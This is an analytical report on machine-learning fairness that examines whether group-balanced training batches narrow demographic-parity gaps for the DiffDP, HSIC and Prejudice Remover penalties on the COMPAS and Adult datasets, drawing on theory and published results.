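# Whether group-balanced training batches reduce demographic-parity gaps on test data

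## Demographic parity, fairness penalties and balanced batches

Demographic parity is a fairness standard that a yes-or-no classifier meets when it predicts "yes" at the same rate for two demographic groups. Many training methods encourage this by adding a penalty that grows as the predictions for the two groups diverge. But models usually learn from small batches of examples, and when one group is much smaller than the other, an ordinary batch contains few members of the smaller group. This report examines whether drawing half of every batch from each group helps these methods narrow the gap in "yes" rates among people who were not in the training data.

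*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the main direct test. Group-balanced batches reduced the demographic-parity gap on test data for all three penalties tried, by between about 5 percent and more than 90 percent. The reason is less certain, because balancing a batch changes the penalty itself as well as the number of people it is calculated from.

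### Two versions of the gap

A classifier $f$ gives each person $x$ a score $f(x)$ between 0 and 1, roughly its estimate of the chance that the true answer is "yes". To turn scores into decisions, someone has to pick a threshold $t$ and count every score at or above it as a positive prediction. The sensitive attribute, here gender or race coded as two groups, splits the people into group 0, with $n_0$ members, and group 1, with $n_1$. The thresholded demographic-parity gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions:

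$$\Delta_t=\left|\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\in\text{group }0}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\ge t]-\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\in\text{group }1}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\ge t]\right|$$

The soft version skips the threshold and compares mean scores:

$$\Delta_{\text{mean}}=\left|\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\in\text{group }0}f(x_i)-\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\in\text{group }1}f(x_i)\right|$$

Researchers measure both the gap in mean scores and the gap in the rate of "yes" decisions, often under the same name, and the two can differ widely. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with eleven people. Group 0 has five members, four with a score of 0.4 and one with 0.9. Group 1 has six, all with a score of 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, so the mean-score gap is zero. But if scores of 0.5 or higher get a "yes", one of the five people in group 0 gets one and so does everyone in group 1, a gap of 80 percentage points.

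The thresholded gap can also be zero when the groups' mean scores differ. In a second example from the same paper, group 0 has scores of 0.35 and 0.55 and group 1 has scores of 0.45 and 0.65. At a threshold of 0.5, each group gets one "yes" out of two, so the thresholded gap is zero, but the mean scores differ by 0.10. Raising the threshold to 0.6 increases the thresholded gap to 0.5 (the paper incorrectly gives 0.67).

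A score of 0.4 is above 40 percent of all possible thresholds, and a score of 0.9 is above 90 percent, so the difference in mean scores is the signed difference in positive rates, averaged over every threshold. In the eleven-person example, group 0's positive rate is 80 points lower for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5 and 20 points higher for thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9. These differences cancel because 0.1 × 0.8 equals 0.4 × 0.2. The mean-score gap can therefore be much smaller than the average thresholded gap. It can never be larger, which Han, Jiang and colleagues prove as a theorem.

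Training methods tend to use the soft version because training works by small adjustments. A small adjustment to a score usually leaves a yes-or-no decision unchanged, so the thresholded gap doesn't show which direction of adjustment would reduce it. The mean score changes with every adjustment. However, a method can do well on the quantity it optimizes and still leave differences between the groups. Han, Jiang and colleagues trained a small neural network on US employment data with the mean-score gap as its penalty. The two groups' mean scores came out almost the same, but the distributions of their scores still differed visibly.

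### Batch training and the three penalties

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), aims to minimize a model's average prediction error on the training data and has no fairness term. At each step, the training program draws a batch of examples, measures the model's error on that batch, calculates how to change each parameter to reduce that error, and adjusts the parameters slightly.

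A fairness penalty adds a second term to what each step tries to lower. For a batch $B$, the penalized loss is

$$L_B=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\lambda R_B$$

where $y_i$ is the true label, $\ell$ is the prediction loss, $R_B$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives back ERM. A larger weight generally buys a smaller gap and costs some accuracy. Both terms depend only on the people who happen to be in the batch, which is why the way of drawing it can matter at all. The finished model does not need to know anyone's group, since training uses that information only to compute the penalty and, with balanced batches, to choose the examples.

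The plainest penalty is DiffDP, which is the mean-score gap of the batch. Writing $m_0$ and $m_1$ for the two groups' mean scores,

$$R_{\text{DiffDP}}=|m_0-m_1|$$

In *Fair Mixup*, Chuang and Mroueh (2021) call this penalty "gap regularization" and use it as a baseline for their own method.

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) compares people in pairs. It asks whether two people from the same group also tend to have similar scores. A function called a kernel measures the similarity; one table of numbers, $K$, holds the similarity in score for each pair in the batch, and another, $L$, holds the similarity in group. For a batch of $n$ people the usual estimate is

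$$R_{\text{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH),\qquad H=I-\frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

The matrix $H$ subtracts averages, so only similarity above the average counts, and the trace (tr) adds up the agreement between the two tables. The kernel determines what kinds of dependence the penalty can detect. With a Gaussian kernel, where similarity falls along a bell curve as two scores move apart, HSIC is zero across a whole population only when score and group are independent. It would be above zero in the eleven-person example, where DiffDP is zero. With linear kernels, the simplest kind, HSIC reduces to the squared covariance between score and group, which is also zero in that example.

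Prejudice Remover, which Kamishima and colleagues published in 2012, uses mutual information: how much knowing a person's group tells one about the prediction. With $m$ for the mean score of the whole batch and $n_g$ for the number of people from group $g$, it comes to

$$R_{\text{PR}}=\sum_{g\in\{0,1\}}\frac{n_g}{n}\left[m_g\ln\frac{m_g}{m}+(1-m_g)\ln\frac{1-m_g}{1-m}\right]$$

(The original sums over people where this version averages, which only rescales the penalty weight.) The formula depends on individual scores only through the group means, so Prejudice Remover is also zero whenever the means agree. Unlike DiffDP, it includes the group shares $n_g/n$.

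The three penalties have very different scales. For a batch with two equal-sized groups whose mean scores are 0.3 and 0.5, DiffDP is 0.20, Prejudice Remover is about 0.021, and HSIC with linear kernels is about 0.0025. A penalty weight of 1 would therefore have a strong effect with DiffDP and almost none with HSIC. The ranges that researchers try reflect this difference. Han, Chi and colleagues (2024) tried weights from 0.2 to 4 for DiffDP and from 50 to 1,000 for HSIC in *FFB*, the paper behind the Fair Fairness Benchmark, an open-source comparison of fairness methods built on 45,079 training runs. Laakom and colleagues follow the settings from that paper.

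### What balancing does to a batch

An ordinary batch is a random sample of the training data, so each group's share of the batch is roughly its share of the data. A balanced batch takes half its examples from each of two groups, whatever their shares. If the smaller group makes up a tenth of the data, a batch of 256 people would include about 26 of its members under random sampling and 128 under balancing.

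| | Ordinary batch | Balanced batch |
|---|---|---|
| People from the smaller group | about 26 | 128 |
| People from the larger group | about 230 | 128 |
| Smaller group's weight in the prediction loss | 10% | 50% |
| Use of each member of the smaller group, relative to ordinary batches | 1 | 5 |
| Use of each member of the larger group, relative to ordinary batches | 1 | 0.56 |

The figures for ordinary batches are averages. In any one batch, the smaller group's count will usually fall between 16 and 35 by chance. Balancing the batches removes both this variation and the group's underrepresentation.

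Balanced batches give the penalty more examples from the smaller group, but they also change the prediction task, as the third row notes. The smaller group's error now has a weight of one half in the average, up from one tenth. Even plain ERM, which has no penalty, would learn a somewhat different model if trained on balanced batches. An experiment that changes the sampling and measures the gap therefore tests several changes at once.

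In their benchmark, Han, Chi and colleagues used batches of 32 for COMPAS and 1,024 for Adult, the two datasets at the center of the 2025 comparison. An ordinary COMPAS batch contains about six women and 26 men; a balanced one has 16 of each. On Adult, an ordinary batch contains about 100 people from the smaller racial group, and balancing raises that to 512.

Batch balancing predates the work of Laakom and colleagues, who introduce it as a new and simple technique that follows from their theory. In experiments on Adult, Chuang and Mroueh filled each batch of 1,000 with 500 people from each gender, and they sampled a dataset of online comments in the same way. So the paper that benchmarks cite for DiffDP already used balanced batches. Chuang and Mroueh did not vary the sampling, though, so their results do not show how much it contributed.

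### Three meanings of "balanced"

In fairness papers, "balancing" refers to at least three different operations. A dataset might have 1,000 people, 100 of them in the smaller group.

Balancing the batches adds no data beyond the records of those 1,000 people. The sampler draws the same 100 people from the smaller group more often, so anything unusual about them, compared with the population they come from, has five times as much influence on the model as before.

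Balancing the dataset changes who is in it. One could collect data on 800 more people from the smaller group, which adds information but costs money, or delete 800 people from the larger group, which discards information. A theorem about datasets with equal groups applies after either change, but it may or may not apply to repeated sampling from an unequal dataset.

Drawing equal numbers from each group does not equalize their base rates, the share of each group whose true label is positive. That requires balancing the labels too. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted 7,214 defendants and found that 51.4 percent of black defendants and 39.4 percent of white defendants had a new arrest within two years. A balanced batch of 32 would have about eight such people among its 16 black defendants and six among its 16 white ones. A classifier that predicted every label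 perfectly would still have a demographic-parity gap of 12 points. Using a fairness penalty to reduce that gap would therefore require some wrong predictions, even with balanced batches.

Some samplers equalize labels as well as groups. Chuang and Mroueh drew 250 people from each of the four combinations of group and label when training for equalized odds, which, unlike demographic parity, requires equal prediction rates among people with the same true label. Each group therefore had a base rate of one half within the batch. Results from such samplers are weak evidence about batches that balance only groups.

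### From training data to new people

A penalty acts on the training data, and what matters in use is the gap among people the model meets later. The training gap is the demographic-parity gap on the data used for training, and the test gap is the same quantity on held-out data. Laakom and colleagues define the fairness generalization error as the difference between the two, averaged over repeated training runs. Rearranged, this gives an identity:

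$$\text{average test gap}=\text{average training gap}+\text{fairness generalization error}$$

(A second definition in their paper, for a slightly different set-up, has the sign reversed. The sign here is test minus training throughout.)

The identity is true by definition, but it helps explain why a test gap changed. Suppose that balanced batches lower the test gap from 0.05 to 0.02. If the training gap was 0.02 both with and without balancing, the generalization error fell from 0.03 to zero, and the model's fairness now generalizes better to new people. If the training gap fell from 0.04 to 0.01, the generalization error stayed at 0.01, and balancing only made the penalty more effective on the training data. Distinguishing these two cases requires the training gap as well as the test gap.

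There is evidence that a method can do better than another on training data but worse on test data. Chuang and Mroueh's fair mixup method smooths the model's predictions along a path of artificial examples blended from members of the two groups. On the Adult dataset, a plain penalty on the demographic-parity gap beat fair mixup on the training data, as expected, because it targets the gap directly. On test data, fair mixup gave a better trade-off between the gap and predictive performance.

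Laakom and colleagues use the mean-score version of the gap in their theory, but they divide each group's total score by the group's size plus 2, so that the formula still works if a sample contains nobody from one group. This shrinks the smaller group's mean more than the larger group's, which has a negligible effect in large samples but slightly distorts the gap in small ones. With 48 women and 202 men, all with a score of 0.5, the formula gives a gap of 0.015 where the true difference is zero.

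### The COMPAS and Adult datasets

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The dataset of the same name comes from the news organization ProPublica, which obtained two years of scores from the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them to court and jail records. ProPublica counted people as recidivists if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some municipal violations. The version that fairness researchers use has 6,172 people, of whom 2,809, or 46 percent, were recidivists. The classifier predicts that label, so a positive prediction is unfavorable to the person.

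Adult has 45,222 records from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, so a positive prediction is the favorable one here. About a quarter of the people in the dataset earned that much. Both datasets have known weaknesses as stand-ins for real decisions, but most work on fairness penalties includes at least one of them.

The benchmark's summary table gives Adult's group ratios as 1 to 2.08 for gender and 1 to 9.20 for race. For COMPAS, it lists the attribute as "age" and gives only one ratio, 1 to 4.25, with a dash in place of the other. That ratio is for gender, since it matches ProPublica's counts of 1,175 women and 4,997 men.

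The race ratio in COMPAS depends on how one reduces six race categories to two groups. ProPublica counted 3,175 black and 2,103 white defendants, with 894 people in other categories. One version in the fairness toolkit AIF360 compares white defendants with black defendants only, a ratio of 1 to 1.51. Another compares white defendants with everyone else, a ratio of 1 to 1.93. Neither the benchmark paper nor Laakom and colleagues state which coding they used. Under either coding, COMPAS is split much more evenly by race than by gender, so balancing batches by race changes their make-up less than balancing them by gender does.

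Han, Chi and colleagues also measured the gaps when nothing is done to reduce them. They trained ERM models ten times on each dataset with different random splits, and report the following gaps in percentage points, with standard deviations across runs.

| Dataset and attribute | Group ratio | Smaller group's share | ERM gap in yes/no predictions | ERM gap averaged over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
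| COMPAS, gender | 1 : 4.25 | 19% | 13.4 ± 2.5 | 5.8 ± 1.1 |
| COMPAS, race | 1 : 1.51 or 1 : 1.93 | 40% or 34% | 16.8 ± 3.5 | 8.2 ± 1.1 |
| Adult, gender | 1 : 2.08 | 32% | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 18.4 ± 0.7 |
| Adult, race | 1 : 9.20 | 10% | 12.2 ± 0.7 | 12.6 ± 0.6 |

The last column matters when comparing papers because the choice of gap measure changes the starting point on COMPAS, though hardly on Adult. On COMPAS, the average over thresholds is less than half the gap in yes/no predictions. The mean-score gap cannot exceed that average, so an unpenalized model has a mean-score gap of at most about 6 points for gender and 8 for race. A COMPAS test gap of 0.06 would therefore be a large improvement if it is a gap in yes/no predictions, but possibly no improvement if it is a gap in mean scores. The COMPAS figures also vary more from run to run, as expected from a dataset a seventh the size of Adult.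 Their standard deviations are roughly four to five times Adult's for yes/no predictions, though less than twice Adult's for the average over thresholds.

The table also shows that the most uneven group split, race in Adult, has the smallest gap in yes/no predictions, while the most even, race in COMPAS, has the largest. Unequal group sizes therefore do not explain the gaps in ordinary models' predictions, so any benefit from balanced batches must come from their effect on training.

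## What theory predicts when groups are unequal in size

Laakom and colleagues derived the idea of balanced batches from a theorem that sets an upper limit on the fairness generalization error. For a training set of a given size, that limit is lowest when both groups are equally large. The limit depends on how much one person can change the demographic-parity gap and how closely the trained model depends on the particular people in its training data.

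### How far one person can move the gap

Take a fixed model and a training set with $n_0$ people from one group and $n_1$ from the other, and replace one person with someone else. If both belong to the same group, only that group's mean score changes. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the group's total changes by at most 1 and its mean by at most $1/(n_g+2)$, where the 2 comes from the adjusted means in the paper's definition of the gap. If the newcomer belongs to the other group, both means change. In every case the gap moves by at most

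$$\beta=\frac{1}{n_0+2}+\frac{1}{n_1+2}$$

Suppose the training set is 1,000 COMPAS records, 190 of women and 810 of men. Replacing one woman's record with another woman's can move the gap by 0.0052, and replacing one man's record with another man's can move it by 0.0012. The sum, $\beta$, is 0.0064. With 500 women and 500 men, $\beta$ would be 0.0040, lower by a factor of 1.6.

The next step is to work out how much a fixed model's gap would vary if one drew the whole training set again. The Efron–Stein inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the variance of any quantity that depends on independent records. Leave out one record, guess the quantity from the others, and note the average squared error of the guess. The variance is at most the sum of these errors over all the records. Laakom and colleagues guess the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that the missing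 record could produce, so the guess is never off by more than $\beta/2$. For $n$ records this gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{gap})\le\frac{n}{4}\,\mathbb{E}[\beta^2]$$

where the average, $\mathbb{E}$, allows for group sizes that differ from one draw to the next. In the COMPAS example, the standard deviation of the gap is therefore at most 0.10. That is a generous limit. A direct calculation for the difference between two group means gives at most about 0.04. The inequality is looser because it treats each of the 1,000 records as if replacing it could always move both means.

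### How much the model depends on its data

A model that someone picks without looking at the data has no reason to show a smaller gap on the training set than on new people. A trained model does, because training has adapted it to the training set. Mutual information measures the extent of that adaptation. For a model $W$ and training data $V$ it is

$$I(W;V)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(W,V)}{p(W)\,p(V)}\right]$$

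This quantity measures how much knowing the training data narrows down which model training will produce. It is zero if the data don't affect the result, and at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, if training only chooses between two ready-made models. It is far higher for a network that memorizes its training examples. Here $V$ contains each person's features and group but not the true label, since demographic parity doesn't depend on it.

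A general inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan connects this quantity to the variance. If a fixed model's gap has variance at most $v$, and large deviations are no more common than under a bell curve with that variance, the generalization error is at most $I/\lambda+\lambda v/2$ for every positive number $\lambda$. The best choice of $\lambda$ reduces this to $\sqrt{2vI}$. Substituting the variance limit gives Theorem 1 of the paper, here in its simplest form:

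$$\text{fairness generalization error}\le\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\beta^2]\,I(W;V)}$$

For a procedure that chooses between two ready-made models, the limit in the COMPAS example is 0.12, or 0.074 with an even split. Even for this simple procedure, both limits exceed the mean-score gap between men and women in unpenalized COMPAS models, which is about 0.06 at most. No gap can be larger than 1, so the theorem places no restriction on the gap once the mutual information reaches 48 nats (126 with an even split), a small amount for a neural network with thousands of parameters. Laakom and colleagues acknowledge that this version can be uninformative and hard to compute.

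To get usable numbers for neural networks, they derive versions with a different information term. They draw records in pairs and flip a coin to decide which member of each pair is used for training and which for testing. The information term measures how much the model's gaps on the two sets reveal about the coin flips. Using 1,050 training runs per data point, they find that the resulting limit has a strong linear relationship with the measured generalization error on COMPAS. But the attribute was gender throughout, so the groups' shares of the data stayed the same. The result therefore supports the theory's predictions about how error varies with method and sample size, but doesn't test its predictions about group imbalance.

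One step in the published proof of Theorem 1 does not hold as written. Laakom and colleagues use Hoeffding's lemma to establish the requirement that large deviations be rare, but the lemma applies to a quantity with a known range, and they supply only a variance. A quantity that equals 1 once in 1,000 draws and 0 otherwise has a tiny variance but does not meet the requirement. If the researcher fixes the group sizes in advance, McDiarmid's inequality supplies the missing step and gives a tighter limit of about $\sqrt{(1/n_0+1/n_1)\,I/2}$. In this version an even split helps less, by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.6 in the COMPAS example.

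### The predicted gain from equal groups

If the mutual information stays the same, Theorem 1's limit improves only in proportion to $\beta$. When two groups make up shares $p_0$ and $p_1$ of a reasonably large dataset, splitting the same total evenly between them lowers the limit by a factor of about $1/(4p_0p_1)$.

| Dataset and attribute | Smaller group's share | Factor by which an even split lowers the limit |
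|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, gender | 19% | 1.6 |
| COMPAS, race | 40% or 34% | 1.04 or 1.11 |
| Adult, gender | 32% | 1.14 |
| Adult, race | 10% | 2.8 |

If groups are defined by race, 10,000 records from the Adult dataset would include about 980 people from the smaller group. This makes $\beta$ 0.00113, compared with 0.00040 if the groups were equal in size.

If this term explained the benefit of balanced batches, the benefit would be largest for race in Adult and almost zero for race in COMPAS, but the measured test gaps for DiffDP show the reverse. The factor also hardly depends on dataset size (for gender in COMPAS, it is 1.58 with 250 records and 1.62 with 2,500), whereas the measured benefit on COMPAS grows with dataset size for DiffDP and HSIC and shrinks for Prejudice Remover. The largest reductions in the test gap are more than tenfold, far greater than a factor of 1.6.

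### Balanced data and balanced batches

Laakom and colleagues draw equal groups in each batch because the theorem's limit is lower when the groups in the training data are equal in size. But $n_0$ and $n_1$ in the theorem count distinct people in an independently drawn training set. The 1,000 records contain 190 women however often the sampler draws them. The table compares balanced batches with three ways of changing the data itself, assuming one nat of mutual information in every case.

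| Training set | Women | Men | $\beta$ | Limit on generalization error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, ordinary batches | 190 | 810 | 0.0064 | 0.144 |
| Original data, balanced batches | 190 | 810 | 0.0064 | 0.144 |
| New sample of 1,000 with an even split | 500 | 500 | 0.0040 | 0.089 |
| Original data minus 620 men | 190 | 190 | 0.0104 | 0.144 |
| Original data plus 620 women | 810 | 810 | 0.0025 | 0.070 |

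Balanced batches do not change the group-size term. Removing data on men until the groups are equal in size does not help either, because the loss of data cancels the gain from balance. The only way to lower the limit is to collect data on more women.

Applying the theorem to a single batch does not rescue the argument. The theorem's general form averages over subsets of $m$ records, and $m$ can be set to the batch size, but the average covers all subsets of that size in the training set, regardless of which ones the sampler used. A typical subset resembles an ordinary batch, with about six women in 32 records.

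Balanced batches can therefore change the theorem's limit only through the mutual information, which they could raise or lower. Each woman in the example now appears 2.6 times as often, which gives the model more opportunity to adapt to her in particular. But a penalty based on 16 women instead of six fluctuates less from batch to batch, which might make the finished model depend less on who was in the sample. The theorem takes the mutual information as given, so it can't be used to determine which effect is larger.

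The theorem also limits the generalization error, whereas the experiment measured the test gap. Suppose a model gives every man a score of 1 and every woman a score of 0, whatever the training data. Its mutual information and generalization error are both zero, but its gap is the largest possible. Laakom and colleagues note that a low generalization error is compatible with unfair predictions across the population. The test gap can also fall without any change in the generalization error.

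Even for the generalization error, lowering the upper limit does not necessarily lower the error itself. In the example with two ready-made models, an even split reduces the limit from 0.12 to 0.074. An actual error of 0.02 is below both limits, so it could stay the same or even rise.

### Other guarantees for unequal groups

Earlier work tied the reliability of fairness measurements to the number of people in the rarest category. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, studied equalized odds, the standard that compares people with the same true label. For a fixed classifier and $n$ records, they prove that the sample and population values of the gap differ, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by no more than

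$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(16/\delta)}{n\,P_{\min}}}$$

where $P_{\min}$ is the population share of the rarest combination of group and label. (The result requires a minimum sample size, which the example below meets.) In COMPAS the rarest combination is women who reoffended. They make up about 7 percent of the records that Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) use in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*. With 1,000 records and 95 percent confidence, the limit is 0.57. If women were half the sample and reoffended at the same rate, it would be 0.36.

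Woodworth and colleagues also give a sample size sufficient to distinguish a classifier with no gap from one with a gap of at least 0.1. At the same confidence and the same 7 percent, that size is about 144,000 records, more than 20 times the number in COMPAS. They see this dependence on rare categories as an incentive to collect more data on minority groups. Sampling the same people repeatedly does not add such data.

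For demographic parity, *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) requires each group's mean prediction to equal the overall mean, with some slack because means in a finite sample contain error. Its algorithm solves a series of ordinary classification problems that weight errors on some people more heavily than on others. It checks the group means on the full training set in every round, so the constraint never depends on a small batch. The algorithm's finite-sample guarantees do not carry over to a network trained with a penalty.

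All these guarantees apply after training, or to one particular algorithm. Bastian and colleagues instead make the guarantee itself the thing that training minimizes. They work in the PAC-Bayesian framework, where one spreads probability over many models, first before seeing the data (the prior, $\pi$) and again afterwards (the posterior, $\rho$). The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)$ measures how far the data moved the probabilities, a role similar to that of mutual information in Theorem 1. They start from a result by Oneto and colleagues, which they extend to demographic parity among other measures. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

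$$\text{population gap}\le\text{training gap}+\sum_{g\in\{0,1\}}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(4\sqrt{n_g}/\delta)}{2n_g}}$$

Each group has its own term, which shrinks with the square root of the group's size. Balance consequently matters less than in Theorem 1. Even if the data did not move the probabilities at all, the two terms would add 0.20 to the training gap in the COMPAS example and 0.17 with an even split, an improvement of 1.2. For race in Adult the factor is about 1.5 where Theorem 1 has 2.8. (Bastian and colleagues count everyone who is not white as the smaller group, which makes it 14 percent of Adult. Under that coding Theorem 1's factor would be 2.1.)

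They then derive a tighter bound and train weighted votes of simple rules to minimize it together with a bound on the error rate. For gender in Adult, one such classifier has a guaranteed gap of at most 5.3 percentage points. Its test gap was 3.8 points and its test error was 20 percent. A randomized version had a test gap of 0.9 points but was wrong 43 percent of the time, while answering "no" for everyone would be wrong 24 percent of the time. For gender in COMPAS, the non-randomized classifier's guarantee is 24 points, well above the 13-point gap that the Fair Fairness Benchmark reports for models with no fairness penalty.

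This algorithm is also the only part of this theory in which the make-up of a batch matters directly. It computes the bound on each batch of 1,024 people, so the quantity that training minimizes depends on how many people from each group are in the batch, and balanced batches would make the group terms smaller. Bastian and colleagues did not compare ways of drawing batches. However the batches were drawn, the final guarantee would depend on the number of distinct people in the training set.

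Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026) prove a result very close to Theorem 1 in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*. If the mutual information between the model and the training data's features and groups is below $\kappa$, the average absolute difference between the population gap and the training gap is at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{p_0}+\frac{1}{p_1}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\kappa+\ln 2}{2n}}$$

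In large samples, Theorem 1 reduces to the same expression without the ln 2. This agreement is useful because the newer proof avoids the faulty step. Zamani and colleagues divide each group's total score by $n$ times the group's true share of the population, instead of by the number of group members in the sample. Each group's figure is then an average of independent terms with a known range, so Hoeffding's lemma applies. The factor $1/p_0+1/p_1$ is 4 for equal groups, 6.5 for gender in COMPAS and 11.3 for race in Adult.

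The number of records the formula requires grows with the square of this factor. To keep the average difference within 0.05, even for a model that had learned almost nothing from its data, the formula requires about 2,200 records with equal groups, 5,900 with COMPAS's gender split and 17,700 with Adult's racial split. These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary. Zamani and colleagues stress that a large bound of this kind is inconclusive about any particular algorithm.

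A penalty that reduces a model's dependence on group does not by itself keep $\kappa$ small. The model can reveal almost nothing about people's groups and still memorize their other features, so its predictions may look fair on the training data but not on new people.

Both $\kappa$ and the mutual information in Theorem 1 are single totals for the whole training set. Balanced batches could make the model memorize less about the larger group and more about the smaller one, whose members each have more influence on the gap, without changing either total. Finding out whether this happens requires training models with and without balanced batches and measuring their gaps on training and test data.

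## Results by method on COMPAS and Adult

Laakom and colleagues trained models with each of three penalties (DiffDP, HSIC and Prejudice Remover) on ordinary batches and again on group-balanced ones. With their largest training sets, balanced batches reduced the average demographic-parity gap on test data by 6 to 92 percent. The gap shrank for every penalty on both COMPAS and Adult, for gender and for race.

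### How the experiment worked

To train on $n$ records, they drew $2n$ at random from the dataset and split them into training and test sets with the same paired coin flips they used to test the theory. They made 21 draws and split each one 50 times, so each average covers 1,050 training runs. Their tables cover six training sizes on COMPAS, from 250 to 2,500 records, and four on Adult, from 7,500 to 20,000. With three penalties, two attributes and two ways of drawing batches, the total is 126,000 runs.

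The test set is as large as the training set. Balancing changes only the training batches, so the groups in the test set keep their natural shares. The COMPAS test set has 2,500 records, about 476 for women and 2,024 for men.

The 21 draws overlap heavily at the largest sizes. Each COMPAS draw takes 5,000 of the 6,172 records, so two draws share about 4,050 people. Each Adult draw takes 40,000 of 45,222, so two draws share about 35,400. The averages cover many ways of dividing these people, but they give less information about how the results would vary with new data. Laakom and colleagues do not state whether the ordinary and balanced runs used the same draws and splits. If they did, much of the chance variation would cancel in the comparison.

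The rest of the set-up follows the Fair Fairness Benchmark of Han, Chi and colleagues. The model is a small neural network with two layers of 256 units. It has about 170,000 parameters on COMPAS, where preprocessing turns each record into 405 numbers, and about 92,000 on Adult, where it produces 101. Both networks have more parameters than training records, which makes it possible for them to memorize individual records.

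Training lasts 150 steps. The learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the parameters, starts at 0.01 and falls tenfold after every 50 steps. Han, Chi and colleagues also mention a rate that starts at 0.001 and halves every 50 steps, but after 150 steps it would still be far above their stopping point. In their experiments, gaps varied much more between runs than accuracy did and became stable once the learning rate was very low.

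Laakom and colleagues do not list their batch sizes. If they used the benchmark's batch sizes, with one batch per step, a COMPAS run would draw 150 batches of 32, or 4,800 examples. The training set has 2,500 records, so ordinary batches would use each record about twice, while balanced batches would use each woman's record about five times and each man's 1.2 times. For race in Adult, with 20,000 training records, ordinary batches would use each record about eight times, while balanced batches would use each record from the smaller group 39 times and each from the larger group four times.

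More seriously, Laakom and colleagues do not state which penalty weights they used, or whether they used the same ones on both datasets. For each penalty, the highest weight in the benchmark is 20 times the lowest (0.05 to 1 for Prejudice Remover). Han, Chi and colleagues found that larger weights generally produce smaller gaps, so different weights could have changed many of the results substantially.

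### Test gaps with the largest training sets

The table gives average test gaps in percentage points, with 2,500 training records for COMPAS and 20,000 for Adult. The column for models without a penalty comes from the benchmark and shows gaps in yes/no predictions. It is only a rough reference point because those models had different training sets.

| Dataset and attribute | Penalty | No penalty (benchmark) | Ordinary batches | Balanced batches | Ordinary gap ÷ balanced gap |
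|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, gender | DiffDP | 13.4 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 8.7 |
| COMPAS, gender | HSIC | 13.4 | 9.8 | 0.8 | 12.3 |
| COMPAS, gender | Prejudice Remover | 13.4 | 13.6 | 12.6 | 1.1 |
| COMPAS, race | DiffDP | 16.8 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| COMPAS, race | HSIC | 16.8 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| COMPAS, race | Prejudice Remover | 16.8 | 15.1 | 14.2 | 1.1 |
| Adult, gender | DiffDP | 16.7 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
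| Adult, gender | HSIC | 16.7 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Adult, gender | Prejudice Remover | 16.7 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Adult, race | DiffDP | 12.2 | 8.4 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Adult, race | HSIC | 12.2 | 8.6 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Adult, race | Prejudice Remover | 12.2 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 5.2 |

In the table here, the lower of the two Prejudice Remover rows for COMPAS is assumed to be the one with balanced batches. In at least one electronic copy of the paper, the label for balanced batches is next to the higher row, and the lower row has no label. The assumption matches the order of every other pair of rows and is consistent with Laakom and colleagues' statement that balancing reduced the gap for all methods. If the labels were the other way round, balancing would have increased the Prejudice Remover gaps on COMPAS by about one point.

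At the largest training sizes, balancing reduced only one of the twelve gaps by a factor of ten or more, the HSIC gap for gender in COMPAS. The median reduction was by a factor of about 3.6. Including the smaller training sets brings the total to 60 comparisons but adds no other tenfold reductions. Laakom and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they write in their table captions that balancing "consistently reduces DP by an order of magnitude". Their main text is more accurate, with a tenfold reduction only "in some cases", though that is still generous because it happened only once.

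Ratios also become unreliable when the balanced gap is very small. For DiffDP and gender in COMPAS, rounding to three decimal places means the true ratio could be from 7.3 to 10.6. The reduction in percentage points is less sensitive to rounding. Nine of the twelve reductions were between 0.9 and 2.5 points. The other three, of 3.9, 6.8 and 9.0 points, all came from HSIC.

### Differences between the penalties

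Balanced batches reduced gaps most consistently for HSIC, by factors of 3.4 to 12.3. For gender in COMPAS, balancing reduced the gap more than adding the penalty did. The gap was 13.4 points without a penalty, 9.8 with HSIC and ordinary batches, and 0.8 with HSIC and balanced batches. For gender in Adult, the penalty accounted for most of the reduction. HSIC with ordinary batches lowered the gap from 16.7 points to 2.6, and balancing removed 1.9 of the remaining 2.6 points.

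DiffDP did much better on COMPAS than on Adult. With balanced batches, its demographic-parity gap was the smallest of the three methods on COMPAS and the largest on Adult. Its weakest result was for race in Adult, where more than half of the benchmark's unpenalized gap remained after balancing.

HSIC's results fit an explanation based on group size a little better than DiffDP's do. HSIC's two largest proportional reductions were for the two most uneven splits, race in Adult and gender in COMPAS. But the more uneven of those two had the smaller reduction, and race in COMPAS, where the groups are closest in size, still had a reduction of 71 percent.

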